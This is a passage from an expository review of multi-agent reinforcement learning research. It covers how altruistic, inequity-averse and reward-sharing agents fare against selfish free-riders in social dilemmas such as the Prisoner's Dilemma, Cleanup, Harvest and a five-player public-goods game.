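Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied mixed populations in which all the agents kept learning. Populations of 16 agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with the same payoffs as before (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), so cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3.

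In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the other agents' latest moves, chose a partner and played one round with it. Each agent used Q-learning to train two neural networks, one to choose partners and one to choose its move based on its partner's last move. Selfish agents learned from their own payoffs. The other agents learned from one of four prosocial rewards or their antisocial opposites.

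| Prosocial type | Reward in each round | Antisocial opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the two players' payoffs | Anti-utilitarian: minus that sum |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | Malicious deontological: +5 for the same act |
| Equality | 1 minus the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum | Inequality: the difference divided by the sum |
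| Kindness | +5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Aggression: +5 for defecting |

These rewards replaced the agent's own payoff instead of adding to it. The utilitarian reward still includes that payoff, and in a two-player game it gives the same incentives as an altruism weight of 0.5. A deontological or kind agent's reward, however, does not depend directly on how much the agent earns.

Tennant and colleagues built nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type, so each population had either one selfish agent or eight. A population with a prosocial majority had 11 prosocial agents, four antisocial ones and one selfish one. They ran every population 20 times.

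Cooperation was highest, at about 70 per cent, in the populations with a utilitarian or kind majority. In those populations 69 per cent of the agents had prosocial rewards, which suggests that the majority did little to make the rest cooperate. Utilitarian agents learned slowly, although cooperating adds 2 to the pair's total whatever the partner does. In the population where they were the majority, cooperation stabilised only after about 13,000 episodes.

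Prosocial agents generally earned lower game payoffs than selfish and antisocial ones, and the deontological agents earned the least, partly because of the partners they chose. A deontological agent loses reward only if it defects against a partner that cooperated last time, so it can avoid the penalty by choosing a partner that defected. The deontological agents learned to do this while cooperating almost all the time. They often chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which defected against them, so the deontological agents received 0 in each of those rounds and their partners received 4.

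Partner choice is a form of assortment that can protect cooperators if they choose one another, but here it paired them with defectors. The deontological agents often did well on their own training reward, especially where they were in the majority, so the exploitation was visible only in the game payoffs.

The worse-off player in each pair earned an average of about 1.5 in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, and its average payoff was also high with an equality majority. In all other populations, including those with a selfish or deontological majority, the average was between 0.5 and 1. Two defectors earn 1 each, so the worse-off player in those populations typically did no better than under mutual defection.

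Selfish agents lost little through their conduct in the selfish-majority population, because most other types chose them about as often as they chose anyone else. Only the malicious deontological and aggressive agents avoided them. The malicious agents did so because they were rewarded for defecting against cooperators, and selfish agents were unlikely to have cooperated.

Selfish agents mostly learned to defect. In the population with a utilitarian majority, the selfish agent cooperated more at first, but its cooperation rate fell to about 10 per cent in the second half of training. The exception was the population with an equality majority, where the selfish agent kept cooperating about 40 per cent of the time.

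The equality reward helps explain this. An equality agent receives 1 if both players make the same move and 0 if they differ, so it gains by defecting against a partner that it expects to defect, which gives the selfish agent a reason to cooperate. But mutual defection earns the same reward as mutual cooperation, and the equality agents cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time. Mutual defection contributed as much to their population's equality as mutual cooperation did. Although the selfish agent's behaviour improved, the population as a whole cooperated less than any other with a prosocial majority.

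These populations had either one or eight selfish agents out of 16, and the number of prosocial agents differed between the two cases, so the results don't establish how losses grow with each additional selfish agent. Most populations also included four antisocial agents, which contributed to the exploitation, so selfish learners did not cause all of the prosocial agents' losses.

Few deep-learning experiments vary the share of selfish agents. SocialJax and Willis and colleagues' 2025 study cover a range of mixtures, but they combine policies that have stopped learning. OpenSocialJax, from 2026, tests one mixed team of language models. None of these experiments keeps a single prosocial type, adds selfish learners one at a time, lets all agents continue learning, and reports the returns of each type. So there is still no direct evidence that the steady losses in the five-player table also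 occur among deep reinforcement learners.

### Favours between households

A simpler simulation compares the same mixture of selfish and social agents with and without a defence against free-riding. In *A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing*, Brooks, Powers and Borg (2020) modelled 96 households that share a limited electricity supply. Each household requests four one-hour slots a day to run its appliances, and at most 16 households can use each slot. The system allocates the slots at random, and the households then try to swap them. A household's satisfaction is the share of its requested slots that it ends up with.

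Selfish households accept a swap only if it gives them a slot they want. Social households also accept a swap that helps the other household if it leaves them no worse off. Unlike contributors in the five-player game, they therefore lose nothing directly by cooperating. But selfish households do not return these favours, so some of the social households' own requests go unmet.

When half the households were selfish and nobody kept a record of favours, the social households were less satisfied than in an all-social population, and the selfish ones were more satisfied than in an all-selfish population. The main exception was at 50 rounds of swaps a day, when the social households had the advantage. That was enough swapping for them to do well but not enough for the selfish households to reach their best result.

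Brooks and colleagues then had each social household record a favour whenever another household accepted its request, and grant harmless swaps only to households to which it owed a favour. Selfish households could no longer get these swaps without giving something in return, and their satisfaction fell. When households could also copy the strategy of a more satisfied household, the selfish strategy almost disappeared. However, copying one of two fixed strategies is much simpler than reinforcement learning. A selfish learner might have found a third strategy, such as granting a few favours that mattered little to it in order to receive more valuable ones.

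The record made much less difference to the average satisfaction of all households. With few swaps a day, or early in a run, the populations without a record did better, even though more of their households were selfish. With copying and enough swaps, the populations with a record were slightly ahead after 500 days. The average alone therefore understates the value of the record, which largely ended the exploitation of social households.

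The protection also slowed populations made up entirely of social households, where there was nobody to guard against. Without a record, these populations could reach near-optimal satisfaction on the first day if they had enough chances to swap, but with one they took about 100 days, because households behaved selfishly until they owed one another favours. *Promoting Social Behaviour in Reducing Peak Electricity Consumption Using Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), which describes a version of the same simulation, gives a practical argument for the record, namely that users can easily understand favours and so judge whether the system treats them fairly.

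### When altruists lower the group's total

In the five-player game, altruists who meet free-riders may do badly themselves, but the group still earns more than it would without the altruists. This isn't true of every game. In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn examine what they call altruistic perversity, in which a population containing altruists does worse than an entirely selfish one.

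Their model has a very large population whose members each cooperate or defect. If a fraction u of them cooperate, a cooperator earns Ru + S(1 − u) on average and a defector earns Tu + P(1 − u). The average payoff over the whole population, which serves as the measure of welfare, is

W(u) = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P.

An altruist cooperates if one more cooperator would raise welfare, W, and defects if it would lower W. Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can reduce welfare below its level in the all-selfish population only if W is convex, meaning that each additional cooperator is worth more than the last. There must also be enough altruists to reach the number of cooperators at which W is lowest. With fewer, the next cooperator always lowers welfare, so the altruists defect too and welfare stays at the all-selfish level.

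The example they use is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20. A defector gains only 1 by exploiting a cooperator, but a cooperator paired with a defector earns 19 less than it would by defecting. The formula gives

W(u) = 18u² − 17u + 20.

If everyone is selfish, everyone defects and earns 20. As the share of cooperators rises from zero, welfare first falls, because most cooperators meet defectors and earn almost nothing. It is lowest, at about 16, when 47 per cent of the population (17/36) cooperates, and then rises to 21 at full cooperation. The next table shows what happens if all the altruists cooperate and all the selfish agents defect.

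| Share of altruists | Each altruist earns | Each selfish agent earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 21.0 | 16.0 |
| 60% | 13.0 | 21.2 | 16.3 |
| 80% | 17.0 | 21.6 | 17.9 |
| 95% | 20.0 | 21.9 | 20.1 |
| 100% | 21.0 | – | 21.0 |

With 60 per cent altruists, the selfish agents gain 1.2 compared with the all-selfish population, the altruists lose 7, and the average falls by 3.7. No altruist has a reason to defect, because one fewer cooperator would reduce welfare further. If all the altruists defected together, the average would return to 20, but each considers only the effect of its own choice. For cooperation to beat the all-selfish result, more than 17/18 of the population, or about 94 per cent, must be altruists.

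Universal defection is another equilibrium in this game. When nobody cooperates, a single cooperator would lower welfare, so altruists defect too, and everybody earns 20. Altruists that learn by small steps would therefore move towards cooperation if more than 47 per cent of the population cooperates at the outset, and towards defection if fewer do.

The 20 per cent drop in welfare that Hill and colleagues highlight occurs at a third equilibrium, where welfare is at its minimum. This equilibrium is unstable because a slight change in the share of cooperators gives altruists a reason to move further in the same direction, so learning agents would be unlikely to stay there. But even in the stable equilibrium where all altruists cooperate, welfare is about 19 per cent lower than under universal defection when altruists make up 60 per cent of the population. The paper analyses equilibria and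 includes no experiments with learning agents.

If W curves downward instead, altruists cannot reduce the group's welfare, but they can still lose by cooperating. In the paper's second example (R = 3, S = 1, T = 6, P = 2), everyone in an all-selfish population earns 2. If 30 per cent are altruists, they earn 1.6 each, the selfish agents earn 3.2, and the average rises to 2.72. (This game isn't a social dilemma by the definition used earlier, because 2R is less than S + T and the group does best when a quarter of its members defect.)

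Research on road traffic had already found similar effects. Selfish drivers choose their own fastest route, while altruists consider the delays they cause to others. Hill and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in one class of road networks, altruism can do the most harm when exactly half of the drivers are altruistic. In another class, where delays rise linearly with traffic and every driver can use every road, altruists always help.

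In the five-player game, each contributor adds 2 to the collective return, so its graph is a straight line, between the upward and downward curves, and altruistic perversity can't arise. The same is true of Tennant and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, where R + P equals S + T. The prosocial agents in those experiments could lose heavily to defectors, but each act of cooperation still raised the total.

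Cleanup comes closer to the harmful case, because the first few cleaners may achieve nothing until others join them. But increasing returns cause harm only if early contributions also lower the collective return. When the river is so polluted that no apples grow, one or two cleaners waste their time but give up no apples. In the version of Cleanup that deducts 1 from an agent's reward for each use of the cleaning beam, the same effort would push the collective return below zero, worse than if everyone had stayed in the orchard.

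## Guilt and envy as defences against free-riders

An altruist keeps contributing when free-riders join its group because its objective gives their gains the same weight as anyone else's. An agent with inequity aversion compares its own reward with the rewards of others, so its gain from contributing depends on how many others contribute, and it may stop when too few do.

### The Fehr and Schmidt utility

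The usual formula comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people often share and cooperate in laboratory experiments but behave selfishly in competitive markets. They assumed that some people care only about their own payoff and that others also dislike unequal outcomes. A player who earns x_i in a group of N has the utility

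U_i = x_i − [α / (N − 1)] × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0),

where both sums run over the other players. The coefficient α sets the strength of envy and β the strength of guilt. (In this section α no longer stands for a learning rate.) Dividing by N − 1 stops the penalties from growing with the size of the group. Inequality among the other players doesn't enter the formula.

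Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. In a two-player game, a player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, the player would be willing to throw the dollar away to reduce the lead, which they find implausible. They put no upper limit on α. A player who is behind and has α = 4 would give up $1 to make the other player lose $1.25. These limits are meant to describe people, so a designer of artificial agents can ignore them.

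### How many free-riders an agent tolerates

Suppose an agent in the five-player game has L co-players who contribute and F who free-ride. If it contributes, it earns 0.6(L + 1) − 1, which is the same as the other contributors and 1 less than each free-rider, so envy costs it αF/4. If it refuses, it earns 0.6L, which is the same as the free-riders and 1 more than each contributor, so guilt costs it βL/4. Contributing therefore changes its objective by

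−0.4 + βL/4 − αF/4,

and the agent does better by contributing when

βL − αF > 1.6.

When a free-rider replaces a contributor, the left-hand side falls by α + β, because the agent has one more co-player to envy and one fewer to feel guilty towards.

When α = β = 0.6, the left-hand side is 2.4 if all four co-players contribute, so the agent contributes too. If one of them free-rides, it falls to 1.2 and the agent stops contributing. When α = β = 0.9, the left-hand side is 1.8 with one free-rider and 0 with two, so the agent tolerates one free-rider but not two. An altruist with w above 0.4 contributes regardless of how many co-players free-ride.

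The next table adds two agents that have guilt but no envy. For learners that are still exploring, the last column shows how often the co-players must contribute, on average, before an agent's gradient points towards contributing.

| Agent | Free-riders tolerated | Average contribution rate needed among the four others |
|---|---|---|
| α = β = 0.6 | 0 | 83% |
| α = β = 0.9 | 1 | 72% |
| α = 0, β = 0.6 | 1 | 67% |
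| α = 0, β = 0.9 | 2 | 44% |
| Altruist, w = 0.5 | 4 | 0% |

In this game, envy only makes agents less willing to contribute, because they cannot punish anyone. Under Fehr and Schmidt's limits on envy (α) and guilt (β), no agent can tolerate more than one free-rider here. Tolerating two would require β to exceed α by more than 0.8, but Fehr and Schmidt assume that β never exceeds α.

A group that keeps contributing beside a free-rider has no protection against it. Four agents with α = β = 0.9 do this, and one selfish learner earns as much among them as it would among altruists. Four agents with α = β = 0.6 stop contributing. As each one withdraws, the others have more free-riders to envy and fewer contributors to feel guilty towards, until everyone earns 0. The free-rider loses its advantage, but the group loses its whole collective return. Fehr and Schmidt also describe how, under certain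 conditions, one selfish player can lead all the others to contribute nothing, even if they care a lot about fairness.

Tolerance can also be fragile during learning. With one selfish learner in the group, an agent with α = β = 0.9 keeps contributing only if the other three contribute more than about 96 per cent of the time. If each of those three refuses in one round out of twenty, as an exploring learner might, the gradient points towards refusing and cooperation breaks down.

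Everyone refusing to contribute remains an equilibrium, however strong the guilt. When nobody else contributes, L is 0 and the condition can't hold. Everyone also earns the same, so nobody incurs a penalty. Learners with α = β = 0.9 need a contribution rate of 72 per cent, so if they start by contributing half the time, they drift towards refusal even without a selfish agent among them. Altruists above their threshold move towards contributing from any starting point.

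The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma works the same way. Against a cooperator, an agent does better by cooperating if β exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), a threshold that also appears in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026). With the payoffs from Leibo and colleagues, the threshold is 0.25. Against a defector, the agent does better by defecting, whatever its α and β.

### Comparing rewards over time

In a grid world, agents receive rewards at different moments. If an agent compared rewards one step at a time, it would be ahead of everyone for the single step in which it ate an apple and level with them again in the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that gradually fades:

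e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t),

where r_j(t) is agent j's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. At each step, an agent receives its environment reward minus the two Fehr and Schmidt penalties, with the totals e in place of the payoffs x. Agents can observe everyone's totals.

Smoothing changes what the coefficients mean. If γλ is 0.95, an apple still counts for 0.6 ten steps after an agent eats it, and a steady lead of 0.1 apples per step builds up to a lead of 2 in the smoothed totals. A guilt coefficient of 0.05 then penalises that lead as heavily as β = 1 would in the single-round formula. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, but these values can't be used directly in the tolerance condition.

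### Guilt in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five policy-gradient learners in Cleanup and Harvest. They compared selfish groups with groups in which some or all agents had either the guilt penalty or the envy penalty.

In Cleanup, groups in which all five agents had the guilt penalty collected far more than selfish groups. Two of the five regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group managed this without fining. But guilt worked only when most or all of the agents had it. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation required a group made up entirely of them. (Elsewhere in the paper they ask only for a large proportion.)

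Under this formula, guilt encourages an agent to clean only if other agents feel guilt too, because an agent incurs the penalty only while it is ahead. If selfish agents in the orchard eat as much as it does, it isn't ahead of them, and if it goes to clean while they eat, it falls behind. Guilt gives it no reason to clean in either case. Among other guilty agents, one that cleans makes those who are eating feel guilty, and they can reduce the penalty by cleaning too.

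"Exploitable" is a somewhat uncertain description of guilty agents. A guilty agent could keep cleaning for the benefit of selfish ones or give up, leaving everybody with few apples. Cooperation fails in both cases, but the selfish agent earns more than the guilty one only if the guilty one keeps cleaning. Hughes and colleagues report only group-wide measures for Cleanup, which don't show whether the guilty agents kept cleaning or gave up. In the five-player game, guilty agents that exceed their tolerance give up.

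### Envy in Harvest

In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. Envy brought a much larger improvement, and it took only one envious agent among four selfish learners. That agent fined the others when they over-harvested, and the group left enough apples for the orchard to keep producing.

The fines explain how one agent could do this. Guilt changes only the objective of the agent that has it, whereas a fine lowers the target's environment reward, which is what a selfish learner tries to maximise. The selfish agents in Harvest could learn restraint simply because the fines for eating too fast lowered their reward.

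The five-player game shows the same effect if contributors can pay to punish. Suppose there are four contributors and one free-rider, and a contributor can pay c to remove the free-rider's entire lead. An envious contributor without guilt no longer has to envy the free-rider, which is worth α/4 to it. But it loses c and falls behind the other three contributors by the same amount, which costs it a further 3αc/4. It gains by punishing if

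c < α / (4 + 3α).

With α = 5, it would sacrifice up to 0.26. The free-rider gains 0.4 by refusing to contribute but loses more than 1 to the fine, so a selfish learner that can expect the fine learns to contribute.

However strong its envy, the contributor would never give up reward worth more than a third of the lead to remove it, because punishing puts it behind the contributors who don't punish. Fining in Harvest requires a much smaller sacrifice, since the punisher loses only 1 for every 50 taken from the target. Removing a lead of 1 would therefore take about 0.02 of the punisher's reward, which an envy coefficient of 0.09 would justify.

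Hughes and colleagues nevertheless found that envy produced cooperation in Harvest in a "grossly inefficient manner", because fines took so much of what the group harvested. They note that people in laboratory games also destroy a lot of value by punishing one another.

An envious agent reacts to another agent's good fortune as it does to free-riding. In another of their experiments, two agents collected apples in separate rooms, one of which started with twice as many apples. The agent in the poorer room could press a button to remove the remaining apples from the richer room. Selfish agents never pressed it, since they had nothing to gain. Envious agents did, although the other agent had not free-ridden on them.

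### Why each penalty worked in only one game

Envy brought no benefit in Cleanup. Fining an agent that stays in the orchard makes staying there less attractive but doesn't directly make cleaning more so. The fined agent still has to discover that it should go to the river and use a different beam there. In Harvest, a fined agent only has to eat less, and keeping away from the agent that fines it may also leave apples on the ground.

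Guilt had the opposite problem, in that it helped more in Cleanup than in Harvest. Hughes and colleagues argue that in Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can quickly discover that cleaning reduces its guilt by producing apples for the others. In Harvest, whether an agent is ahead depends on which apples happen to be near it at the time, so guilt is a poor signal of whether it is harvesting too fast. Agents can also strip an orchard at the same rate, and guilt can hardly restrain them if none gets far ahead. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports two-agent Harvest experiments in which selfish agents ate most of the apples early and still had an equality of 0.99.

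Hughes and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument based on what agents learn first. Over a short horizon, a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount, c. If x out of N agents cooperate, a defector is ahead of the group's average by (d − c)x/N, and guilt subtracts β times this lead. Cooperating is then better even in the short term if

x/N > 1/β.

Like the tolerance condition, guilt requires enough cooperators to begin with. Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning in Cleanup produces several, presumably because nobody can eat until someone cleans. In Harvest, agents first learn to eat quickly, so there are few cooperators for them to feel guilty about out-earning. Envy works only when there are defectors to punish, and early learning produces them in Harvest but not in Cleanup.

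The argument about envy is weaker than the one about guilt because it assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Avoiding the agent that fines may be a form of cooperation, and agents that fine may avoid hitting one another for fear of retaliation. The second reason can't explain their most striking result, in which only one agent was envious.

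They also tested whether the timing of the penalties mattered. Delaying the guilt penalty in Cleanup removed its benefit, and delaying the envy penalty in Harvest stopped the envious agents from policing effectively. This supports their claim that inequity aversion helps partly by giving agents an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later. The defence therefore depends on prompt and accurate information about what everyone earns.

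### Fairness rewards in 2026

The four 2026 papers considered here change how agents compare rewards, how strongly they respond to the difference, or both. All four train these agents only with others of the same type, and use separate groups of selfish learners as a baseline. The results therefore don't show how the new rewards hold up against free-riders, though in some cases the formulas give an indication.

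One weakness of guilt is that an agent can reduce it by earning less as well as by helping others earn more. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports that inequity-averse agents in two-agent Cleanup became more equal mainly because the free-rider left some apples for its partner, not because the pair cleaned more. In a more extreme case, Mohamed and colleagues gave the agents in Cleanup a strong guilt penalty based on everyone's true rewards, and the agents stopped eating. An agent that had just eaten looked far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples would soon grow for the cleaner.

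Their method takes those future apples into account and doesn't require agents to see one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from theirs. It also estimates the future reward it would get in another agent's position. Using both estimates, five inequity-averse agents shared the cleaning and the apples almost equally and collected about 1,350 apples per episode. The poorest agent earned more than twice as much as the poorest in a group that compared true rewards.

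This could be useful against selfish co-players, whose owners may have no reason to disclose their rewards. But training still requires the other agents' observations and actions, which their owners might also keep private. The method also depended on a full view of the map. When agents saw only a 15 × 15 window, inequity-averse groups without memory collected nothing, because the estimates of future reward were misleading in unfamiliar surroundings.

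In Mohamed and colleagues' Harvest experiment, seven agents that were all envious ended with a collective return of −1,935. They used inequity aversion based on true rewards, the design that Hughes and colleagues introduced, and either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Even if nobody ate an apple, a total that low is equivalent to at least 38 successful fines per episode. Envious agents may thus restrain selfish ones in one set-up and harm each other in another. The two experiments differ in the learning algorithm, the map and the number of agents, so they don't show which of these caused the different outcomes.

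A different approach combines fairness with altruism. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which carries the header of a 2022 conference, uses the objective

[(1 − w) × own return^ρ + w × other's return^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The returns include future rewards, so an agent that cleans now gets credit for apples that grow later. At ρ = 1, this is the ordinary altruism formula, and lower values of ρ favour equal returns. The paper gives ρ = 0 as the value at which agents ignore inequality, but this doesn't fit the formula.

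With w = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, pairs of agents learned a difficult version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse pairs. In every run with selfish agents or agents that shared a common reward, one agent cleaned and the other free-rode.

These agents would do little to resist a selfish learner. In the five-player game, an agent with the same settings contributes no matter how many free-riders it meets, with the weight of 0.7 divided equally among the co-players and negative returns treated separately as in the paper. It behaves like an altruist because the gains its contribution brings to others outweigh the added inequality. The paper also notes that its agents tend not to punish free-riders.

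In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to set the strength of guilt from human data instead of choosing it by hand. In an existing experiment, 40 people chose between safe payoffs and lotteries, sometimes for a partner as well as for themselves, and regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered people's happiness when they had made the choice themselves than when the partner had. This gave a guilt weight of 1.118.

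They then trained two agents that took turns choosing either a safe payoff or a lottery for both of them. An agent that chose the lottery incurred a penalty equal to the guilt weight times the amount by which its partner's payoff fell short of the lottery's average. With a weight of 1.118, agents chose the safe option 45.9 per cent of the time, close to the 48.4 per cent for people. The rate was 39.8 per cent with a weight of 1 and 10.1 per cent with no penalty.

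The human data give little reason to prefer 1.118 to these alternatives. The estimate had a standard error of 7.39 and a p-value of 0.44, so the data are also compatible with no guilt. Mehta and Shah trained each version with only one random seed, so it is hard to tell whether the small difference in weight caused the difference between 39.8 and 45.9 per cent.

Their guilt also differs from Fehr and Schmidt's in that it penalises an agent for a bad result of its own choice, whether or not the agent is ahead. The penalty doesn't depend on how the partner behaves when its turn comes, so a guilty agent would have the same incentive to be careful with a selfish partner as with a considerate one. Like altruism, this kind of guilt doesn't limit how much free-riding an agent tolerates.

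All these comparisons become harder when agents differ in what they can earn. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents in a version of Harvest where an apple was worth 1.5 to half of them and 0.5 to the rest. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the agents with the lower rewards fell behind and received such large penalties that they stopped moving. Under the angle-based form of social value orientation, with a target of equal rewards, they fired mainly at the agents with higher rewards, whether or not those agents were over-harvesting.

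Demir and colleagues addressed this by measuring each agent's running total against the lowest and highest values that agent had reached so far. An agent at its own highest value scores 1, whatever an apple is worth to it. They also let the strength of the social penalty differ between agents. Agents shared estimates with others they could see, so none needed constant access to everyone's rewards. In Harvest, the low-reward agents no longer singled out the high-reward ones. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking the other player's coins harms that player, inequity-averse agents with these changes learned to collect only their own coins.

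However, adjusting for each agent's own range could hide a persistent free-rider. If a free-rider in the five-player game earns 2.4 in every round of an episode and the four contributors each earn 1.4, all five running totals rise steadily from zero. Every agent is therefore always at its own highest value and scores 1. The contributors' envy is then zero, and the free-rider's guilt would also be zero even if its objective included a guilt term.

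## Reward exchange and the effect of one agent that keeps its reward

Guilt and envy change an agent's objective, but each agent still keeps all the reward it earns. Under reward exchange, each agent keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. This can give even a selfish learner a reason to contribute, provided that enough agents share their rewards.

### The self-interest level of the five-player game

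When one of the five players contributes, its own reward falls by 0.4, and it bears a proportion s of that loss. Each co-player's reward rises by 0.6, and the contributor receives (1 − s)/4 of each gain. After the exchange, contributing therefore changes its reward by

−0.4s + 4 × 0.6 × (1 − s)/4 = 0.6 − s.

The agent does better by contributing if s is below 0.6, so the game's self-interest level is 0.6. Replacing s with 1 − w in the slope 0.6 − s gives w − 0.4, the slope for an altruist with weight w, as expected when everyone takes part. Once all five contribute, each agent gives away as much reward as it receives, so everyone ends up with 2.

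The same calculation works when agents share rewards unequally. An agent's *own stake* is the proportion of its own reward that it keeps, and its *outside stake* is the sum of the proportions it receives of its co-players' rewards. Contributing lowers the agent's reward after sharing by 0.4 times its own stake and raises it by 0.6 times its outside stake, so the agent gains by contributing when its outside stake is more than two thirds of its own stake.

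### When one agent keeps everything

Suppose four agents follow the exchange and the fifth is a non-sharer, which keeps all its own reward but still receives a share from each of the others. A sharer's own stake is still s, but its outside stake falls from 1 − s to 3(1 − s)/4 because it gets nothing from the fifth agent. The four sharers now contribute only if s is below 9/17, or about 0.53. The non-sharer has an own stake of 1 and an outside stake of 1 − s, so it contributes only if s is below one third.

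These two thresholds divide the values of s below 0.6 into three ranges. The table gives an example from each, with rewards after transfers.

| s | Four sharers | Non-sharer | Each sharer gets | Non-sharer gets | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Refuse | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Contribute | Refuses | 1.225 | 3.1 | 8 |
| 0.2 | Contribute | Contributes | 1.6 | 3.6 | 10 |

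At s = 0.5, the non-sharer free-rides on both the contributions and the transfers. Each sharer earns 1.4 from the game, keeps 0.7 of it and receives 0.175 from each of the other three sharers. The non-sharer earns 2.4 from the game and receives another 0.7 in transfers. If the sharers were instead altruists with w = 0.5, who transfer nothing, each would keep its 1.4 and the free-rider would get only 2.4.

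At s = 0.2, the non-sharer contributes because it receives a fifth of every sharer's reward. It loses 0.4 by contributing but gets back 0.48 through the transfers. It no longer free-rides on the public good, but it still receives transfers without making any. All five agents earn 2 before transfers, so collective return and equality, calculated from environment rewards, reach their best possible values. The inequality appears only in the rewards after transfers, where the non-sharer gets more than twice as much as each sharer. The sharers still do better than at s = 0.5, because they gain more from the fifth agent's contribution than they lose by giving away more of their reward.

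At s = 0.55, contributions stop. An altruist with the matching weight of 0.45 would keep contributing because it values the non-sharer's gains, whereas a sharer receives none of them. The non-sharer loses too, because it would have earned 2 by sharing. An agent that could choose its own share and foresee the others' response would therefore share at s = 0.55 but refuse at s = 0.5, where refusing raises its reward from 2 to 3.1.

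A selfish learner may not foresee that the others will stop contributing. At s = 0.55, it gains 0.9 as soon as it stops sharing, if the others are still contributing. The others then lose only 0.0175 each by contributing, while an ordinary selfish learner loses 0.4. By Russell and colleagues' equation, they therefore need about 23 times as many updates as that learner to stop contributing, and the non-sharer can profit throughout that period.

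The incentive to contribute is also weak at s = 0.5. With one non-sharer, a sharer gains 0.025 by contributing, compared with 0.1 when everyone shares, so it learns to contribute a quarter as fast. A second non-sharer reduces each remaining sharer's outside stake to 0.25, below the one third it needs, and all contributions stop. The next table gives the thresholds for each number of non-sharers.

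| Non-sharers | Sharers contribute if s is below | Non-sharers contribute if s is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.27 | Never |

Lowering s makes the group more tolerant but exposes the sharers to greater losses. At s = 0.2, two sharers keep contributing beside three non-sharers and end up with 0.08 each, while each non-sharer gets 1.28. A lone sharer stops contributing at any positive s because it has no outside stake.

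### Excluding the non-sharer

If the four sharers divided their transfers among themselves and paid the fifth agent nothing, each sharer's outside stake would return to 1 − s and the threshold would return to 0.6. The same is true for any group of two or more sharers. At s = 0.5, each of the four would get 1.4 instead of 1.225, and the non-sharer would get 2.4 instead of 3.1.

Exclusion protects the transfers but not the public good. At low values of s, it leaves the sharers worse off, because the non-sharer has no reason to contribute without transfers. At s = 0.2, the sharers get 1.4 each if they exclude it and 1.6 if they share with it. Exclusion also lets the others keep contributing when one agent refuses to share. When s is between 0.53 and 0.6, an agent that refuses would therefore get 2.4, instead of the 0 it would get without exclusion, so it no longer has a reason to share.

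### The self-interest level in matrix games

Willis and colleagues (2023) call a dilemma resolved when the choices that maximise the group's total reward are also each player's best choices, whatever the others do. This is stricter than requiring full cooperation to be an equilibrium, since a game can have several equilibria and players may not settle on the same one. Players are indifferent at exactly the self-interest level.

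The level for a two-player game depends on how much a defector gains and how much its partner loses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, defecting always raises a player's reward by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3. These effects balance when s × 1 = (1 − s) × 3, so the level is 3/4. In Chicken, defecting against a cooperator raises the player's reward by 1 and lowers its partner's by 2, so the level is 2/3. Stag Hunt has the same level, but there players are tempted to defect against another defector. The level measures how much sharing a game requires but doesn't distinguish greed from fear.

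In a group of n players, the level is at least 1/n, because at s = 1/n the exchange amounts to a team reward, and cooperating raises the group's total. When a fixed benefit is split among more players, the level falls for the same reason that the altruism threshold rises.

Equal division can be wasteful when an agent's actions affect only some of the others. Willis and colleagues therefore define a *general self-interest level*, which lets each player give different proportions of its reward to different co-players. They compare two three-player games in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and provides benefits worth 3. In the first, each of the other two players receives 1.5, and players can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards whether or not they share equally. In the second, one neighbour receives the full 3. Players can still keep at most 3/5 under equal division, but they can keep up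 to 3/4 if each shares only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it. As more players join the second game, the general level stays at 3/4, while the level under equal division falls towards zero.

A linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints, calculates the general level. It maximises the smallest proportion that any player keeps, while requiring that cooperating be every player's best choice whatever the others choose. Five players require 80 constraints, and the number more than doubles with each additional player. In one test game, the solving time roughly tripled with each extra player and reached 86 seconds for 17 players.

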